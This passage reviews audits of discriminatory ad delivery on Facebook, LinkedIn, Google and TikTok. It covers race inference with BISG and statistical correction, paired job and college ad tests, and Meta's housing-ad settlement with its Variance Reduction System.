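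In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann examine how such estimates affect a paired-ad audit. They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, and labelled people Black or white when the probability passed 50%, the threshold that Meta uses. Of the people labelled Black, 50.3% were not Black, while 14.4% of those labelled white were Black and another 3.2% were neither. If an auditor used these labels to build an audience meant to have 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people, it would actually have 9,621 Black people and 19,460 white people, a split of 33% to 67%.

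The researchers then worked through a hypothetical audit with a known skew. One ad reaches 6.5% of everyone in the audience. The other reaches Black people at 0.87 times that rate and everyone else at 1.13 times. An auditor who requires a Z above 1.64, the usual 5% threshold for a test in one direction, would see the following:

| Basis for race | Black share, skewed ad | Black share, neutral ad | Gap | Z |
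|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 43% | 50% | 0.07 | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 48% | 50% | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 28% | 33% | 0.06 | 3.73 |

When race is inferred, the auditor misses a real skew. The calculation is nearly the same as for people who have moved. Subtracting the two error rates, 0.503 and 0.144, from 1 leaves about 0.35, and multiplying by that factor reduces a gap of 6.5 points to a little over two. On Facebook, the auditor would still need the location proxy to read the result, and the proxy's errors would shrink the gap further.

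The correction uses the known error rates to work backwards. Let a be the share of Black people in the audience who saw the skewed ad, and b the share of everyone else. Facebook's report, read through the labels, shows that the ad reached 976 of the 15,000 people labelled Black and 1,065 of the 15,000 labelled white. That gives two equations:

- 0.497a + 0.503b = 976 / 15,000
- 0.144a + 0.856b = 1,065 / 15,000

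The solution is about 5.7% for a and 7.3% for b. Given the audience's true make-up, these rates imply that 544 Black people and 1,429 white people saw the ad. The auditor repeats the calculation for the other ad and compares the corrected shares.

This is a good way to estimate the size of a skew, but the corrected Z of 3.73 overstates the evidence for one. The correction magnifies chance fluctuations along with the real gap, and the test then treats the corrected counts as direct observations. Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, labelling errors produce no gap when delivery is unskewed, so the uncorrected test is already a fair test of whether any skew exists. Chance alone would produce a Z of 1.39 or more about 8% of the time, and rescaling the same counts doesn't strengthen that evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not its variance,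 and they checked the method using simulations rather than real ads.

They also assume that delivery responds to people's true race. If Facebook instead steered an ad by neighbourhood, labels that partly depend on neighbourhood could exaggerate the racial gap.

A safer remedy is to use a larger audience or a stricter threshold for assigning race. In the simulations with 10,000 people and a 50% threshold, auditors using inferred race missed true gaps of about 4.5 to 13.5 points that they would have detected with true race. With 150,000 people, they missed only gaps of three points or less. Raising the threshold to 90% with 10,000 people narrowed the range of missed gaps to about 4.5 to 6.5 points, but this excludes everyone whose name and address do not point strongly to one race.

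## Later audits of LinkedIn, Google and Meta

Facebook could argue that it showed the 2019 lumber job ads mostly to men because more men were qualified for the jobs. Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, allows preferences based on "bona fide occupational qualifications", meaning requirements necessary for the job. It is unclear whether the law covers ad platforms, but a platform it did cover could try to use this exception. In 2021 Imana and colleagues redesigned the paired test to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation for skewed delivery.

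### Similar jobs at different employers

They still ran two ads at the same time to the same audience and compared the results with a Z test. But both ads in a pair were now for the same kind of job, at employers whose workforces differed.

- **Delivery drivers:** Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men according to a British pay report, and Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women.
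- **Software engineers:** Nvidia, where women made up 19% of all staff, and Netflix, where they held 35% of technical jobs.
- **Sales staff:** Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers. Nationally, women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealerships and 62% at jewellery shops.

Delivering pizza for Domino's and delivering groceries for Instacart require the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain why an Instacart ad would reach relatively more women than a Domino's ad. The researchers suspected that a platform's models might learn from past data who tends to work at each company and direct the ads accordingly.

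The ads showed a logo or an office and linked to real vacancies. Each had a budget of $50, ran for up to a day and used a conversion objective, under which the platform looks for likely applicants. The researchers ran every pair on both platforms with three audiences, for nine comparisons per platform.

Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn does not report gender, so the researchers used county as a proxy for it. They uploaded lists of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names, or around 100,000 accounts per list.

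On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew toward the makeup of the employers' existing workforces. When the researchers switched to the Reach objective, the gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine were still significant. On LinkedIn, eight of nine comparisons showed no significant skew.

The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. For example, women may respond more to an Instacart ad because they already shop there, and a system that targets likely applicants would then show the ad to more women. Imana and colleagues would still object to this skew because it is unrelated to who can do the job.

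Imana and colleagues report that a 2020 investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, replicated the original Facebook findings with European audiences and also examined how Google delivered job ads.

### What the LinkedIn result rules out

LinkedIn hides a county if two or fewer people there saw the ad, so the auditors could not assign a gender to many of the impressions. These are the results for one of the audiences:

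| Ad | Men | Women | Share of women | Impressions in hidden counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49% | 41% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54% | 44% |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 53% | 43% |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53% | 44% |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 52% | 33% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 46% | 31% |

The share of women in the Instacart ad's audience was five points higher than in the Domino's ad's, as the researchers had predicted. But with so few impressions, Z was about 1.6, below the 1.96 they required. The gap had to be about 6.5 points to pass. A true gap would have to be over nine points for a test of this size to detect it four times out of five.

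The other two pairs do not suggest a hidden pattern. The Nvidia and Netflix ads had nearly identical audiences. The jeweller's ad reached relatively fewer women than the car dealer's, which is the opposite of what was predicted.

Errors in the proxy could also have hidden a skew. The LinkedIn lists contained only first and last names, so a James Smith on the list could match another James Smith in a county where the researchers had uploaded only women. The researchers would then count him as a woman. Such errors make any real gap look smaller. The Facebook results did not have this problem. Some of the Facebook ads also drew several thousand impressions, so the Z-scores alone exaggerate the contrast between the platforms.

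The only significant LinkedIn result, for sales jobs, had a Z of about 2.15. Nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this is weak evidence of skew. The audit makes a large gender skew on LinkedIn unlikely for these three kinds of job in early 2021, but it does not rule out a modest one. It did not test for skew by race.

### For-profit and public colleges

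The same three researchers then adapted the design to education ads. The concern with job ads is that a group misses an opportunity, but for-profit colleges' ads may harm the group that sees more of them. Students at these colleges tend to default on more loans and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. One pair was Strayer University, whose students are 79% Black, and Colorado State University, whose students are 7% Black. All six colleges offered online degrees, and all except Monroe College, which admitted 49%, accepted most applicants. This limited the influence of location and academic record.

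As in 2019, the researchers inferred race from media markets. They used flipped pairs of audiences, each with 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. Each ad ran on Meta's platform for 24 hours with a $50 budget. In the neutral versions, both ads had the same headline except for the college's name and showed a picture of the campus or a logo.

In all six neutral tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users. Five of the differences were statistically significant, and the conclusions held after a correction for multiple tests. The difference that was not significant came from one of the two runs pairing American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State University. American InterContinental's students are 29% Black, the lowest share among the for-profit colleges, so a weaker result there fits the hypothesis that the system reproduces existing enrolment patterns.

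The researchers next used images from the colleges' own advertising. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' ads more often showed white ones, so the researchers chose one representative ad for each. This widened the gap for all three pairs. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap grew from 7 points to 11. The colleges share responsibility for this extra skew because they chose the pictures, but they did not control how strongly the pictures affected Meta's ad delivery.

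A third set of ads promoted DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. All three ads reached relatively more Black users than the ads for public universities did, and two of the differences were significant. The DeVry ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the Colorado State ad.

Matching colleges is harder than matching delivery jobs, because a college's ad could be more relevant to users who know its name or have relatives who went there. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing non-elite colleges and advertising to people in a state where none of the colleges is based, but they could not eliminate it. They argue that the result still matters under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns outcomes regardless of intent and would require Meta to justify the difference.

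### The settlement and its formula

Meta was already changing how it delivered housing ads when the college ads ran. A federal court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022, in the case that grew out of HUD's charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. For housing ads, it also stopped using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and it agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery.

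The education audit credits earlier audits with supporting the legal action. HUD's original charge came before the 2019 paper, so it could not have relied on the published results. But the department's 2022 complaint concerned the problem the earlier audits had measured. It alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing ads to an audience that differed by sex and race from the people eligible to see them.

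Meta called its solution the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta (2023) announced that it would also use the system for employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

The VRS compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received on Meta over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences across groups:

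variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, but Meta delivers 25% of an ad's impressions to Black users and 45% to white users, with the other groups unchanged. The variance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) = 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from Black users to white users to match the eligible ratios.

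While an ad runs, the VRS repeatedly estimates this variance and adjusts the ad's bids up or down for particular users. Meta uses people's self-reported gender and estimates their race with BISG. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to reduce variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, counting only ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

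In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out several ways to meet these targets without giving more people access to opportunities. The formula counts impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would qualify as perfectly balanced. A platform could also reduce variance by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group without reaching anyone new in the other.

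The targets also weight every ad equally, regardless of size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, exempting the largest 19% would exclude 79% of all impressions. This loophole is hypothetical, and the researchers do not show that Meta used it.

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, recalculated the variance from data Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so an independent audit could still add evidence.

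### Running the same ad with and without the VRS

Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad and labelled only one as a housing ad, which they inferred would activate Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). They advertised products other than housing, because an unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each for gender and race with three audiences, which gave 36 pairs, and each ad had a $20 budget for 24 hours.

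Imana and colleagues had to give up one of the controls in the original design. When Ali and colleagues compared different ads, they targeted both at the same people, so the ads faced the same rival advertisers. Two identical ads would compete with each other for those people, so Imana and colleagues gave each copy a separate, randomly selected audience. Competition was then equal only on average, because rival advertisers might have bid more for one audience than the other. Random selection makes a large difference unlikely, and repeating the tests also helps.

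Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Chance differences between audiences are very unlikely to explain such a consistent change. Gender variance had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS.

The baseline is less certain because outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of their own VRS ads, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, since the variance would still have looked low if the VRS had steered every ad toward the same wrong ratio. The tests show that the VRS made the audiences of very different ads more alike, but they cannot confirm that it steered them toward the correct ratio.

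The VRS copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. For the hair-product ad, both groups being compared lost reach in four of six tests, so the balance in those tests came partly from showing the ad to fewer people. Differences in competition could distort the average changes in cost and reach more easily than the racial result, because those changes are smaller and prices depend directly on rival bids.

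Meta's voluntary extension to employment and credit ads appeared weaker than the system for housing ads. Black users received 43–44% of the hair-product ad's impressions when it had a housing label and 55–60% when it had an employment or credit label, close to the 60–65% without any label. The settlement set no targets for employment or credit ads. But these results come from only one ad, which had nothing to do with jobs or credit.

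The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did. Housing advertisers cannot do this themselves, since Meta does not let them target by gender or race, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

The court's supervision was due to last through June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists no extension, so it gives no basis for treating the housing targets as binding in late 2026. Meta may still run the VRS voluntarily. A paper presented at a conference the week the supervision was due to end describes the VRS as still in use.

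### A government campaign on Google Search

For that paper, Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency promoting a website for small-business owners. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. Corpus and Koenecke analysed 31 weeks of Google Search ads from 2024, using Google's gender labels of "male", "female" and "unknown".

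The agency ran two campaigns that differed only in bidding strategy. When Google maximised clicks, men received 55.0% of impressions among people of known gender. When it maximised conversions, in this case further clicks on useful links within the website, men received 48.6%. Men clicked on the first campaign's ads at a higher rate than women did, which may explain why they received more of its impressions.

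This comparison resembles a paired test of the bidding strategy. But the study's main measure of skew is the distance from an even split, which would not count as evidence about the platform in a paired audit. An uneven split could arise because more men searched for business terms or because rival advertisers bid more for women. Corpus and Koenecke acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause.

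A public agency can use this method because it needs no voter records or test ads, and it measures a real campaign. An agency that wants to reach women equally needs to know whether it is failing, even if it cannot tell whether Google or the market is responsible.

The method also depends on labels that Google infers and outsiders cannot check. People labelled "unknown" may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out could exclude some of the people a public service most needs to reach. Google does not let advertisers target this group alone, so Corpus and Koenecke alternated between two arrangements for six weeks in early 2025. One campaign targeted women while another targeted men and unknown users, and then they swapped the groups.

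They conclude that including unknown users reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting men and women separately. The evidence that it reduced the skew is thin. In the campaign that maximised clicks, the male share of impressions fell only from 55.0% to 54.7%, well within the margin of error. Targeting the genders separately reduced it to 52.2%, but cost more per impression. The two periods were also months apart, so other conditions may have changed.

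Budget splitting looked cheap in the Meta audit because Imana and colleagues compared it with the VRS, and expensive in Corpus and Koenecke's study because they compared it with leaving the campaign alone.

### Studying what users receive

Unlike the audits above, which all start with an advertiser's campaign, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) collected data from users. For three months, a browser extension recorded the Facebook ads shown to 132 people, along with Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser had chosen its audience. The researchers classified more than 32,000 ads and asked participants which ones they disliked and why.

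Problematic ads, such as scams and clickbait, made up about 10% of the ads a typical participant saw, but some participants saw more than three times that share. Older people saw more deceptive ads and clickbait, and Black participants saw more clickbait. To check whether the platform contributed to these differences, the researchers examined ads open to every adult in the US. These accounted for 22% of the problematic ads, and exposure to them still differed between demographic groups.

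That rules out explicit targeting as the cause for those ads, but not competition from other advertisers or differences in when people used Facebook, which paired ads would have controlled for. The panel did, however, capture real scam ads, which researchers could hardly run as an experiment.

Two 2026 studies of TikTok used automated accounts instead of people. One of them, *The DSA's Blind Spot* by Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, explicitly borrowed the idea of pairing. The researchers created three pairs of accounts, each with one minor and one adult who had the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. The researchers found no sign of profiling in the formal ads shown to the minors' accounts, but they did find it in influencers' paid promotions and brands' own promotional videos.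 These fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement because nobody pays TikTok to promote them.

In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) varied the price of the phone, the age and gender suggested by the account, and how the account interacted with videos. Across two experiments, 56 accounts saw more than 80,000 videos, about 30% of them ads. The most expensive phone received the smallest share of ads, and the cheapest received the largest discounts.

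TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so Sabri and colleagues cannot tell whether advertisers or TikTok's delivery system caused these differences. Datta and colleagues faced the same problem with simulated users on Google in 2014.
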